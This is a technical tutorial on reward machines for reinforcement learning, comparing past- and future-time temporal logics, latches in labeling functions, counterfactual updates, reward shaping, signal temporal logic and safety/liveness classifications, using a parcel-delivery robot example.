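Suppose the robot has n parcels to deliver in any order. The formula is `O a₁ ∧ O a₂ ∧ … ∧ O aₙ`, where aᵢ is the delivery of parcel i, and n bits are enough to track it. An automaton with explicit states needs a state for every set of parcels already delivered, or 2^n in total. That is 8 states for three parcels, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. None of these states can be merged, because any two different sets leave different parcels to deliver.

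If the order of the parcels is fixed, the formula for three parcels is `O(a₃ ∧ Y O(a₂ ∧ Y O a₁))`. The bit for a later parcel can be set only if the bits for all earlier ones are set, so only n + 1 combinations occur rather than 2ⁿ.

With bits, therefore, the designer does not have to write out a huge automaton and the computer does not have to build one, but the number of situations stays the same. A Q-learning agent still needs separate estimates for every combination of bits it encounters. A neural network can take the n bits as n inputs and may generalize between combinations, but the logic does not guarantee that it will.

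### Why future-time formulas can need larger automata

Many specification tools instead use formulas about the future, with operators such as X ("at the next step"), F ("at some time from now on"), G ("always from now on") and U ("until"). On finite traces, this language is called LTLf. Such a formula describes the whole episode from its first step. The formula for the parcel task is about equally short in both languages. In LTLf it is `G ¬drop ∧ F door_opens ∧ F(at_goal ∧ last)`, where `last` marks the final step.

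The two languages can express exactly the same conditions, but in the worst case their automata differ greatly in size. Consider a formula with m temporal subformulas. If it is about the past, each subformula is true or false at any point in the episode, so the automaton has to distinguish at most 2^m combinations. If it is about the future, the subformulas do not have values yet, so the automaton has to store what the rest of the episode must still satisfy. This can be any "and/or" combination of subformulas, and there can be as many as 2^(2^m) combinations with different meanings. For m = 3, the limits are 8 and 256, and for m = 4 they are 16 and 65,536.

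De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues derive the same gap from automata theory. They translate a formula into an alternating automaton, a compact type whose transitions can require several continuations to succeed at once, and whose size grows only in proportion to the formula's. Converting this automaton into an ordinary deterministic one can increase its size doubly exponentially, but a 1981 result shows that the increase is at most singly exponential if the deterministic automaton reads the trace in reverse. A past-time formula is a future-time formula read from the end of the trace, so the smaller increase applies to it. The worst-case time for solving a Markov decision process with such rewards is likewise exponential in the size of past-time formulas and doubly exponential in the size of future-time ones.

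These are worst-case limits, and typical performance can be better. De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti note that the best translators from LTLf to automata perform well in practice, even though they use an intermediate step with a far worse theoretical bound.

A formula written in the future-time language can be converted to the past-time language to get a smaller automaton, but the best conversion that De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues found can make the formula triply exponentially longer. The same is true in the other direction, and they left open whether a better conversion exists. Replacing each operator with its mirror image does not preserve the formula's meaning. In one of their examples, it turns "the robot is in the room and got a permit earlier" into "the robot is in the room and will get a permit later".

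More recent work has narrowed the question. Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2026), in *An optimal pastification algorithm for LTL[X, F] and LTL[X,G]*, give a conversion into past-time formulas that is only singly exponential, for formulas whose sole temporal operators are X and F, or X and G. For the full future-time language, the best known method is still triply exponential. One of their examples shows where the growth comes from:

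`F((p₁ → F q₁) ∧ (p₂ → F q₂))`

If pᵢ means "alarm i is ringing" and qᵢ means "someone answers alarm i", the formula requires a moment when every alarm that is ringing gets an answer, either then or later. The algorithm first splits the formula into four cases, according to whether each alarm is silent at that moment or gets an answer. With n alarms, the same split gives 2^n cases.

No algorithm can avoid this growth altogether. *Succinctness of Cosafety Fragments of LTL via Combinatorial Proof Systems (extended version)* (2024) proves that some conditions with a future-time formula of length proportional to n need a past-time formula of length exponential in n. Past-time formulas can also be exponentially shorter than future-time ones, as Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2023) showed in *LTL over Finite Words Can Be Exponentially More Succinct Than Pure-Past LTL*.

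*LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) compares standard future-time logic with an extension of PPLTL to infinite traces, on the problem of constructing a strategy that satisfies a formula whatever the environment does. The problem takes exponential time for the past-based logic and at least doubly exponential time for the future-time logic. Some past-based formulas are also exponentially shorter than their future-time equivalents, so longer formulas can't fully explain the past-based logic's lower complexity for tasks that never end.

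Past-time formulas are a good fit when the condition is naturally about what has happened, as with drops and doors. The bound alone is not a good reason to convert a long future-time specification.

Neither language can express everything an automaton can. De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues show that PPLTL expresses exactly the star-free patterns, which exclude counting in cycles. Suppose a detector reports only `toggle`, the MiniGrid action that both opens and closes the door. A door that starts closed is open after an odd number of successful toggles. An automaton can track this with two states, but no formula built from Y, O, H and S can express it. The designer can write the automaton directly, use an extension of the logic that adds regular expressions, or have the detector report openings and closings separately.

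### Bits and automata compared in planning

Planning experiments show how much the bits save in practice. Unlike a learning agent, a planner receives a full description of the actions and their effects and searches for a sequence that reaches the goal. De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti built Plan4Past, a tool that adds the stored bits to the description of a planning problem. Every action then updates the bits by the rules above, and an unmodified planner does the search.

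They first measured the overhead by rewriting ordinary goals as `O(goal)`, which adds one bit to the state without making the task harder. They tested 102 block-stacking problems (Blocksworld), 150 problems of moving passengers by elevator, 30 block-stacking problems in which actions can go wrong, and 40 driving problems with a risk of flat tires (Triangle Tireworld). In all four domains, the planner took about as long as it did on the original problems.

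They then compared Plan4Past with two tools that build the automaton explicitly, FOND4LTLf and LTLFOND2FOND, with limits of 300 seconds and 4 GB of memory. The elevator goal was to serve every passenger in any order, the case where n bits replace 2^n states. As the number of passengers grew from 3 to 20, the other tools ran out of time far earlier than Plan4Past. The same happened with blocks when the required sequence grew from 2 to 20, even though a fixed order needs few states. The work of constructing and encoding the automaton must therefore matter as well as its minimal size. The advantage was smaller when actions could go wrong. With blocks, Plan4Past did about as well as FOND4LTLf and sometimes better, and in Triangle Tireworld all the tools solved few problems.

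Bonassi and colleagues ran a larger comparison on problems where actions always succeed. Every tool used LAMA as its planner, with limits of 1,800 seconds and 8 GB. One competitor, Exp, builds an automaton that can be exponentially larger than the formula. The other, Poly, keeps the encoding small but adds artificial actions between real actions to update the automaton. Some goals came from earlier work by Torres and Baier, who developed Poly, and the others were new.

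| Domain | Goals | Problems | Solved by Plan4Past | Solved by Exp | Solved by Poly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rovers | earlier | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Blocksworld | earlier | 15 | 15 | 8 | 15 |
| Openstacks | earlier | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Rovers | new | 40 | 33 | 22 | 6 |
| Blocksworld | new | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Openstacks | new | 30 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Elevator | new | 29 | 29 | 29 | 4 |
| Total | | 152 | 122 | 80 | 48 |

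The totals are somewhat biased in Plan4Past's favor, because Bonassi and colleagues wrote the new goals in past-time logic first and then translated them for the other tools. They also left out one family of earlier goals, with nested "until" operators, because they found no easy past-time version. On the remaining earlier goals, Plan4Past and Poly both solved all 32 problems, though Plan4Past was much faster, averaging 1.4 seconds in Blocksworld compared with Poly's 20. About 94% of the actions in Poly's plans for these goals were artificial.

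The comparison with Exp is more informative about how bits and automata differ. During the search, the planner examined a similar number of states with either encoding, and in the elevator problems it averaged 232 seconds with Plan4Past and 228 with Exp. Most of the difference came from preparing the problem. Plan4Past finished this step within 10 seconds for about 95% of the problems, while Exp could prepare only 7 of the 21 new Blocksworld problems.

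For reinforcement learning, this suggests that storing bits reduces the work of setting up a long specification, but not that the agent will learn faster. With the parcel's four states, that work is negligible either way, so the designer can choose whichever form is easier to check. Bonassi and colleagues checked their own formulas by converting each past-time formula and its future-time counterpart into minimal automata and testing whether the two were identical. Their table of standard patterns includes a corrected future-time formula for one PDDL3 operator, "hold-after".

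## Storing the history in the labeling function

The event detector can store the bits `dropped` and `opened` itself and report finished conditions such as `never_dropped`. This doesn't have to change any reward, but it changes what the agent can observe and can interfere with two techniques that speed up learning with reward machines. It also makes some conditions much easier to specify, especially those that involve measurements, time windows or counts.

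### A detector with a latch

A latch is a stored bit that an event sets and that stays set until something resets it. This detector uses one to report `never_dropped`:

```
at the start of each episode:
    dropped := false

at each step from s to s' by action a:
    if the parcel falls during the step:  dropped := true
    label := empty set
    if not dropped:                       add never_dropped
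    if the door opens during the step:    add door_opens
    if the robot is at the goal
       with the parcel in its grip:       add at_goal
    return label
```

The detector updates the latch before it builds the label, so `never_dropped` is already false at the step of the fall, like `H ¬drop`.

The reset is easy to forget because an ordinary labeling function has nothing to reset, and code for reward machines already returns the automaton to its starting state at the beginning of each episode. If the latch keeps its value, then after a single drop the agent gets no goal reward in any later episode. A program that trains on several copies of the environment at once also needs a separate latch for each copy. Otherwise, a drop in one copy spoils the deliveries in all of them.

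A latch also makes the label depend on the order in which the detector processes the steps. Many learning algorithms keep past steps in a replay buffer and draw them at random. A memoryless labeling function can recompute the label of any stored step, for instance after the designer fixes a bug in the function, but a detector with a latch has to reprocess the whole episode from the start.

### Moving the memory into the automaton

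If the detector's memory has finitely many values and its only inputs are memoryless labels, an automaton can store that memory instead without changing any reward. Let x be the memoryless label at a step, which contains events such as `drop`, and let m be the detector's memory, which starts at m₀. At each step, the detector outputs the label y = h(m, x) and changes its memory to g(m, x). The reward machine starts in state u₀. In state u, it outputs the reward ρ(u, y) and moves to δ(u, y).

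The new machine reads x directly. Its states are the pairs (u, m), and it starts in (u₀, m₀). On label x, it does the following:

- It pays ρ(u, h(m, x)).
- It moves to (δ(u, h(m, x)), g(m, x)).

Before the first step, both systems hold the same values u₀ and m₀. Suppose they hold the same u and m before some step. Both receive the same x, so both compute the same y, output the same reward and hold the same values afterward. By induction, they output the same rewards on every trace.

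If the detector's memory has k values, the new machine has at most k times as many states as the old one. For the parcel, the machine that reads `never_dropped` has the states *waiting*, *ready* and *done*, and the latch has two values. This gives six pairs, some of which can merge:

| Pairs | Reward still possible | State in the event encoding |
|---|---|---|
| *waiting*, latch clear | 1, after the door opens | *waiting* |
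| *ready*, latch clear | 1 | *ready* |
| *waiting* or *ready*, latch set | none | *failed* |
| *done*, latch clear or set | none | *done* |

The result is the four-state machine from the beginning. *Failed* and *done* could merge too, since neither gives any further reward, but a reviewer will want to tell them apart.

The argument fails if the memory is an unlimited counter or an exact real number, because the new machine would need infinitely many states. It also fails if the detector uses information that x does not contain, such as a raw camera image. The designer can sometimes fix this by adding a proposition to x.

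Memory can also be moved from the automaton to the detector. A detector could simulate the entire reward machine and signal only when to give a reward of 1, which would leave the automaton with a single state. Any division of memory between the two can produce the same rewards. However, the division affects what the agent can learn, because its policy normally receives the automaton's state but not the detector's memory.

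### A latch that the policy cannot observe

Suppose the robot has opened the door and stands one step from the goal and one step from a repair desk. In half of the episodes, it slipped on the way, and the parcel hit the floor and bounced back into its grip within a single time step, so the environment state afterward is the same as if it had not slipped. Only an impact sensor registers the fall, and only the detector receives its signal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 if the parcel never fell and 0 otherwise. Reaching the repair desk always gives 0.6, and either choice ends the episode.

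If the latch is inside the detector, the machine is in *ready* in both cases, and the policy has to make the same choice in both. If the policy receives the latch, it can choose differently:

| Policy | Reward without a drop | Reward after a drop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to the goal | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always go to the desk | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Go to the goal if the latch is clear, otherwise to the desk | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

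Choosing at random between the goal and the desk gives an average between 0.5 and 0.6, so the best policy without the bit earns 0.6. More training doesn't help, and neither does a neural network with a memory of earlier observations, because none of those observations show the slip.

Hiding the latch lowers the best average reward only if the best action depends on it. Suppose a drop has probability d and the desk gives reward c. Without the bit, the robot loses d·c on average by always going to the goal, or (1 − d)(1 − c) by always going to the desk, so the bit raises the best average reward by the smaller of the two. Here they are 0.3 and 0.2, so the bit adds 0.2. If the desk gave no reward, the bit would add nothing, because the robot should then go to the goal whether or not there was a drop.

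Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, measured what such missing memory can cost. In their tasks, the history changes how the environment behaves, while the reward depends only on the present. In a simulated gene therapy, the patient's symptoms tend to get worse until the agent has visited certain gene sites in the right order, and after that they tend to improve. In a traffic task, a certain pattern of signal changes permanently increases congestion. The agent's observation does not include whether the change has happened. The table shows the average final returns over 50 training runs, where 100 is the most an episode can give:

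| Agent | Gene therapy | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with an automaton inferred during training | 83.6 | 64.2 |
| Neural network with the last four observations | 38.1 | 46.1 |
| Q-learning without the automaton's state | 32.0 | 21.2 |
| Neural network with the current observation only | 10.6 | 29.3 |

In both tasks, Q-learning with the correct automaton from the start ended within about 0.1 points of Q-learning with the inferred automaton. Using the last four observations recovered part of the loss. This is possible here because the relevant events are visible when they happen, but it would recover none of the loss after the invisible slip.

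The simplest remedy is to give the latch to the policy as an extra input, as *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler, 2020) does. In an earlier method, the agent's state was a list of the last τ environment states. With 100 positions and τ = 10, there are up to 10²⁰ such lists. The paper replaces the list with the current state and a few "flags" that summarize progress on each part of the task.

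The policy should receive the latch itself, because it may not be able to infer the latch's value from the label. If the detector combines everything into one proposition, `clean_delivery`, the label is empty until the robot reaches the goal, whether or not there was a drop, and by then it is too late to choose the desk.

### Reusing one experience for every machine state

The designer of a reward machine knows how it would respond in any of its states. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this to learn more from each step through counterfactual updates. After the agent moves from s to s′ by action a, their method computes, for every machine state u, what the reward and next machine state would have been if the machine had been in u, and updates the value estimates for all of these cases.

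Suppose the robot steps onto the goal without having opened the door. With the event encoding, the label contains only `at_goal`, and the single step gives three useful updates:

| Assumed machine state | Reward | Next machine state |
|---|---|---|
| *waiting* (the actual one) | 0 | *waiting* |
| *ready* | 1 | *done* |
| *failed* | 0 | *failed* |

The robot has earned nothing, but it has learned that the same step would pay 1 after the door has opened.

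Counterfactual updates can improve learning substantially. In one test, a simulated running robot had to go back and forth between two points. With counterfactual updates, it averaged 9 laps per episode by the end of training, while the same learning algorithm without them was still no better than random after 30 million steps. The method requires one update per machine state at every step, instead of a single update.

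The method works because the machine's state does not affect the environment. Action a in state s leads to s′ with the same probability whatever state the machine is in, as *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also points out. Each imagined experience is therefore a fair sample of what would happen in that machine state, and Q-learning with these updates still converges to an optimal policy.

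A hidden latch breaks this guarantee. Suppose there are two routes to the spot next to the goal. Robots that come through the door never slip, so they arrive in *ready* with the latch clear. Robots that go around the door always slip, so they arrive in *waiting* with the latch set. When a robot in *waiting* steps from this spot onto the goal, its label contains `at_goal` but not `never_dropped`. The counterfactual update for *ready* uses this label and records a reward of 0, although every robot that actually arrives in *ready* would get 1.

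If each route accounts for half of the recorded steps onto the goal, the estimate for *ready* settles near 0.5. This is below the desk's 0.6, so a robot with a clean parcel and an opened door goes to the repair desk. Ordinary Q-learning, which updates only the machine state the robot was actually in, would learn the correct value of 1 and therefore a better policy than the technique meant to speed up learning.

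If the policy receives the latch as part of the environment state, the updates are valid again, because the record of 0 now applies only to "*ready* with the latch set". However, each step then updates only cases with the same latch value as the real episode. If the latch is in the automaton instead, the agent can also learn about episodes without a drop from an episode with one.

Corazza and colleagues need a similar restriction. In their tasks, the automaton's state determines which of two sets of transition probabilities applies, so they reuse a step only for automaton states with the same set. Until the inferred automaton tracks the active set correctly, even these updates can use samples from the wrong set.

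Counterfactual updates require an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from experience its current policy did not produce. A designer cannot use them with an on-policy method such as PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common way to train neural network policies. This objection to a hidden latch then does not apply, but the loss from 0.8 to 0.6 remains.

### Shaping rewards that the automaton cannot compute

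The parcel task gives no reward until the delivery, which makes it hard to learn. Reward shaping adds small intermediate rewards. In the potential-based version, the designer assigns a number Φ, called the potential, to each state and adds γ·Φ(new state) − Φ(old state) to every reward. This does not change which policies are optimal.

Toro Icarte and colleagues compute Φ automatically from the reward machine. They treat the machine as a small decision problem in which the agent can choose any label at each step, calculate the best value v(u) obtainable from each state, and set Φ(u) = −v(u). For the first parcel machine with γ = 0.9, v is 1 in *ready* and 0.9 in *waiting*. The agent therefore earns an extra 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09 for each step in which the machine stays in *waiting*, and an extra 0.1 for each step in which it stays in *ready*. This gives the agent a reason to open the door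 long before its first delivery.

If the detector instead reports `never_dropped` and `door_was_opened`, the machine needs only two states, *working* and *done*. The value of *working* is 1, so every step before the delivery earns an extra 0.1, whether or not the door has opened. The shaping no longer rewards the robot for opening the door, because the automaton does not record whether it has opened. The designer could add the latch to the potential by hand, but calculating its value automatically requires specifying which events set the latch, which is the information the larger automaton contains.

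Even a visible state can fail to help. In the version of the machine that accepts an opening and an arrival at the same step, one label takes *waiting* to *done* with a reward of 1. The calculation allows any label at any time, so *waiting* and *ready* both get the value 1, which removes the incentive to move from one to the other. The designer can prevent this by excluding labels that cannot occur from the calculation.

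Losing this shaping matters more in some environments than in others. In experiments by Toro Icarte and colleagues, shaping helped Q-learning in grid worlds but did not help in environments with continuous states. In one continuous environment, with many tasks at once, it made every method worse.

### Conditions that suit the detector

Some rewards depend on history that a finite automaton cannot store exactly. For example, a reward might depend on the largest tilt of a parcel so far, which is a real number. A detector can store this number in one variable. A finite automaton is enough for the condition "the parcel never tilted by more than 20 degrees", which needs only a proposition for the threshold and one bit of memory.

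An automaton can track time windows, but this takes extra states. To check whether the parcel has been tilted for the last 10 steps, a detector can keep a count of consecutive tilted steps that stops at 10. An automaton needs a separate state for each count from 0 to 10, which can multiply the size of the rest of the machine by 11. Counting events causes the same growth.

A detector can also serve several tasks. If ten reward machines use `never_dropped`, the designer writes and tests the latch once, and each machine stays small enough to read. But Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, doubt that labeling functions are easy to reuse. They argue that a labeling function must be general enough for many tasks and specific enough for each one, so the designer has to either keep extending it or anticipate every task. This is less of a problem for a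 basic condition like `never_dropped` than for one that only one task needs.

### RM-STL

*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) describes RM-STL, a system whose labeling function receives the whole history of the episode instead of a single step. The function evaluates formulas in signal temporal logic (STL), which describes real-valued signals over time windows. The reward machine uses the results as propositions.

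An STL formula has a numerical score called robustness, which is positive if the signal satisfies the formula and negative if the signal violates it. For "the tilt stays below 20 degrees for 10 steps", the robustness is 20 minus the largest tilt in that window. During an episode, part of the window may still be in the future, so the detector computes a lower and an upper bound on the score. A proposition becomes true when the lower bound rises to a chosen threshold, or when the upper bound falls to a chosen threshold.

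Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use this design because STL handles real-valued signals directly, and because translating temporal formulas into automata tends to produce large machines that obscure the original task. They add the machine's state to the agent's observation and can also add the robustness values. They advise using formulas with short windows for the events, because a long formula's score gives little information until the episode is nearly over, which makes it hard to keep the reward Markov.

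They tested the system in three environments, using PPO each time. In the first, a MiniGrid agent had to pick up a key and open a door. They trained five agents with RM-STL and five with ordinary PPO on each grid size:

| Grid size | Reward, RM-STL | Reward, PPO | Steps, RM-STL | Steps, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.949 | 0.176 | 16 | 238 |
| 7 | 0.972 | 0.972 | 12 | 12 |
| 8 | 0.963 | 0.767 | 21 | 121 |
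| 9 | 0.977 | 0.782 | 17 | 143 |
| 10 | 0.972 | 0.775 | 25 | 182 |
| 11 | 0.978 | 0.393 | 23 | 589 |
| 12 | 0.979 | 0.197 | 27 | 926 |

On the largest grid, ordinary PPO averaged 0.197 with a standard deviation of 0.44, which is what one successful run and four failures would give. RM-STL therefore made success more reliable, but the one agent that succeeded without it did about as well as those trained with it. The experiment does not show that STL was responsible, because ordinary PPO also lacked the machine's state and the rewards attached to its transitions. A plain reward machine with the events "has key" and "door open" could express the same task.

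The second environment makes better use of STL. A cart balancing a pole had to visit region A on the left, then move to region B on the right and stay there. It earned 1 per step at first, 2 per step after reaching A, and 10 per step in B. Some agents stayed on the left and kept collecting 2 per step. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues added a second reward machine that ends the episode when an STL formula becomes true. The formula is true if the cart stays on the left side for 300 steps, starting at some step between 100 and 200. With this machine, all ten training runs reached a total reward of about 3,000, while some of the ten runs without it remained at about 800.

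A plain automaton for this formula would need more than 5,000 states, because until step 200 it has to track both the step number and the length of the current stretch, while the detector needs only two counters. The formula can cover the entire 500-step episode, which goes against the advice about short windows. The policy also might not be able to tell how soon the episode will end, but this does little harm because it should move toward B either way.

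The third environment was a simulated highway, where the agent should avoid collisions, drive fast and prefer the right lane. Three of the event formulas cover windows of 10 steps, such as "too close to a car in front for 10 steps". Formulas covering 100 steps served only to evaluate the trained agents. Performance improved during training at all the reward settings tested, and changing the setting for time spent outside the right lane changed how often the agent used that lane. This shows that a designer can adjust the behavior through the machine, but the experiment did not include an agent trained without RM-STL for comparison.

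Adding the robustness score to the observation does not always give the policy the detector's full memory. Suppose the highway agent has been too close to another car for 3 steps in one episode and for 9 in another. In both cases, the 10-step window may still include the moment when the other car was farthest away. The score depends on that moment, so it can be the same in both episodes, although the agent is much nearer to a penalty in the second.

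*Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation* (2022) describes a related limit for flags. If the time windows of all the formulas end at the same step, the current state and the flags are enough to make the agent's input Markov. The further apart the windows end, the more past states the input must include.

### Counters, clocks and numerical conditions in the machine

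*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to the reward machine so that it can handle numbers while its memory stays visible. In one task, an agent collects a random number of letters, makes exactly one coffee for each letter and delivers everything. The machine with counters needs three working states and two counters, however many letters there are. An ordinary reward machine needs more states as the maximum number of letters grows.

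The policy receives the counter values along with the machine's state, and counterfactual updates also run over all possible counter values. These updates remain valid because the counters, like the machine's state, do not affect the environment. The agent still has to learn what to do at each count, so a short description of the machine does not by itself make the learning problem small.

*About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) does the same with clocks. For example, its machines can require a taxi to pick up a passenger by a deadline. With whole-number clocks, the memory stays finite because the machine can treat all times beyond its largest deadline as equal. The policy receives the clock values, and the counterfactual updates also use other clock values and waiting times. This consistently gave higher returns in the paper's experiments.

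Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, made the opposite choice to RM-STL: they translated the STL formula into an automaton with clocks and gave the policy the automaton's states and clock values. In five simulated control environments, they compared this approach with agents that received the last 5, 50 or 500 values of the relevant signal, and with a recurrent network, which learns its own summary of the past. The easier task was to reach two regions in order without entering an unsafe area. The harder one also required returning to the center within 30 steps of each visit.

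On the easier task, their agents soon satisfied the formula in every test episode, and the others did worse in all but one environment. On the harder task, their agents stayed at or near the optimum, while the others' results fell substantially. But the other agents also trained on a different reward, the robustness score, so the difference may not be due to memory alone. The memory can also fill up, because a formula can create many simultaneous deadlines and the memory had room for 50 entries. When it is full, the system discards any new entry and treats it as a failure.

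Krug and Neider remove the labeling function. In their symbolic reward machines, each transition has a condition on the raw environment state, such as "x is at least 2 and less than 3". All the memory is then in the machine's state, so counterfactual updates work as before. Krug and Neider prove that Q-learning with these updates converges to an optimal policy. In an earlier design by Zhou and Li, both the conditions and the reward functions could depend on the whole history. Krug and Neider object that suitable history-dependent reward functions would, in theory, make the machine unnecessary.

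In the parcel example, a symbolic machine can move from *waiting* to *failed* when the grip is empty and to *ready* when the door is open. These transitions are correct only if the door starts shut and the parcel can leave the grip only by falling, because the conditions use the new state but not the previous state or the action.

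## Safety, liveness and the moment a condition is judged

One drop refutes "never dropped", but nothing confirms it until the episode ends, because the robot can still drop the parcel at the next step. One opening confirms "opened at some time", which cannot be refuted until the episode ends. These limits apply whether the detector or the automaton stores the bit, and a designer who overlooks them can write a machine that gives its reward at the first step.

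### Definitions

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run as an endless sequence of states and a property as a set of runs. Their two definitions are:

- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that puts the whole run in P.

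"Never dropped" is a safety property because the first drop violates it and nothing later in the run can repair the violation, whereas a liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite number of steps.

A guarantee property is one where every run in P has a finite beginning whose every continuation is also in P. The term comes from a classification that Manna and Pnueli described in 1990. Guarantee properties are exactly the negations of safety properties. Many of them are also liveness properties, but not all:

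| Condition | Safety | Guarantee | Liveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot never drops the parcel | yes | no | no |
| The robot opens the door at some time | no | yes | yes |
| The robot opens the door at some time, with no drop before that | no | yes | no |
| The robot opens the door again and again, forever | no | no | yes |

The third condition is not a liveness property because it can no longer be satisfied after an early drop. The table allows any sequence of labels, including sequences the environment would never produce.

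The operators in a future-time formula often show which kind of property it expresses. Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques*, note that "eventually" and "until" require something to happen within finite time, while "always" and "weak until" hold unless something violates them within finite time. So "no drop until delivery" requires a delivery, but if "weak until" replaces "until", a robot that holds the parcel forever also satisfies the formula.

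Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, show how to find the two parts from an automaton. In the parcel machine, *done* is the only accepting state:

- For the safety part, delete every state from which the machine can no longer reach an accepting state, and make all the others accepting. This deletes *failed*, and the result accepts every run without a drop before the delivery.
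- For the liveness part, delete the same states, but send each transition that led to them to a new accepting state. The result accepts every run that contains either a clean delivery or a drop before one.

A run that satisfies both parts must contain a clean delivery, since the safety part excludes the early drop. With this split, a reviewer can check separately whether the machine catches every forbidden event and whether it requires the robot to achieve anything.

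The task as a whole is a guarantee property, because drops after the delivery do not affect the machine. If the robot must never drop anything afterward either, the task combines a safety property with a guarantee property. De Giacomo, Hagemeier and colleagues (2026) study such combinations, called obligations, in *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations*. They note that obligations are common, making up 25 of the 55 patterns in a well-known catalog of specifications.

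### Verdicts before and at the end of an episode

A monitor that follows an episode can do better than report "true so far" or "false so far". Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, use four verdicts. A condition is currently satisfied if it is true of the trace so far but some continuation would violate it, and permanently satisfied if no continuation would. Current and permanent violation are defined in the same way. The unlucky episode gives these verdicts:

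| Step | "Never dropped" | "Opened at some time" | Clean delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | currently satisfied | currently violated | currently violated |
| 2 and 3, after the door opens | currently satisfied | permanently satisfied | currently violated |
| 4 to 6, after the drop | permanently violated | permanently satisfied | permanently violated |

The designer can compute the verdicts from the automaton in advance. An accepting state means permanent satisfaction if the automaton can reach only accepting states from it, and current satisfaction otherwise. A non-accepting state means permanent violation if the automaton can reach no accepting state from it, and current violation otherwise. For the parcel, *done* means permanent satisfaction, *failed* means permanent violation, and the other two states mean current violation.

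This calculation covers only the automaton, not the environment. If the robot falls into a pit it can't leave, the automaton stays in *waiting* and the verdict remains "currently violated", although delivery is now impossible. Winkler and colleagues describe a similar error with numbers. Suppose x must increase at every step and equal 2 at some point. After the values 0 and 3, the automaton still has a path to an accepting state, but no increasing sequence can follow that path.

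*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) explains that every current verdict becomes final when the episode ends. "Never dropped" is then true if there has been no drop, and "opened at some time" is false if the door has stayed shut. A time limit can therefore refute a condition that nothing else could refute, because it ends the episode.

Ending an episode also changes the meaning of conditions that require endless repetition. On a finite trace, "at every step, the door opens now or later" is true exactly when the door opens at the last step, because no later step remains. Alpern and Schneider extend a finished run by repeating its final state forever, which gives the same result. So if episodes end, a designer cannot use such a condition to make a robot keep patrolling, but could require a specific number of rounds instead.

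### Four properties from one formula

For behavior that never ends, *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* defines two logics that apply a finite-trace formula to the beginnings of an endless trace. The formula refers to the future in LTLf+ and to the past in PPLTL+. A quantifier in front specifies at which steps the formula must be true. De Giacomo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives*, spell out the four quantifiers in terms of positions i and j:

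| Written | True if | Kind of property |
|---|---|---|
| ∀φ | φ is true at every step | safety |
| ∃φ | φ is true at some step | guarantee |
| ∀∃φ | for every i, φ is true at some j ≥ i | recurrence |
| ∃∀φ | for some i, φ is true at every j ≥ i | persistence |

Recurrence means that φ is true at infinitely many steps, and persistence means that it is true at all steps from some point on. Let φ be "no drop since the last pickup, or no drop at all", which is the weak version of "since". If no step contains both a drop and a pickup, four robots compare as follows:

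| Behavior | ∀φ | ∃φ | ∀∃φ | ∃∀φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never drops the parcel | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Drops it once, picks it up and never drops it again | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Drops it and picks it up again, forever | no | yes | yes | no |
| Carries it for a while, drops it and leaves it there | no | yes | no | no |

For `H ¬drop`, three of the four properties are the same. Once this formula becomes false it stays false, so if it is true at infinitely many steps, it is true at every step. The exception is `∃(H ¬drop)`, which requires only that no drop occurs at step 1. For `O door_opens`, the exception is `∀(O door_opens)`, which requires the door to open at step 1. The other three require only that it opens at some step.

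All four properties use the same finite automaton for φ. For "every step", the construction turns each rejecting state into one that the automaton can never leave, so a single failure is final. For "some step", it does the same to each accepting state, so a single success is final. For recurrence and persistence, the transitions stay the same. Recurrence requires the automaton to visit accepting states infinitely often, and persistence requires it to visit rejecting states only finitely often (Hausmann, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis*). For φ above, a monitor can never reach a final verdict on either property, because the robot may always drop the parcel or pick it up later.

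Designers who have specifications in standard future-time logic can convert them to LTLf+ with a translation by Weinhuber and colleagues, the first of its kind. The translation starts by rewriting the formula in a normal form, which can make it exponentially longer. The remaining steps take time proportional to the length of the rewritten formula.

### A guard that fires at once

The property `∃(H ¬drop)` corresponds to a typical mistake in reward machines. Suppose the detector reports `never_dropped`, and the designer writes a transition from *waiting* to *done* that requires only `never_dropped` and gives a reward of 1. The robot has not dropped anything at step 1, so the machine moves to *done* and gives the reward before the robot has done anything. Every policy that avoids a drop at the first step earns the same reward, so the agent learns nothing about delivery.

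The mistake is harder to notice when it occurs later in the machine. If *waiting* leads to *ready* on `door_opens`, and *ready* leads to *done* on `never_dropped` alone, the robot gets its reward one step after opening the door. The reward rises during training because the robot learns to open the door, but the robot has no reason to go to the goal.

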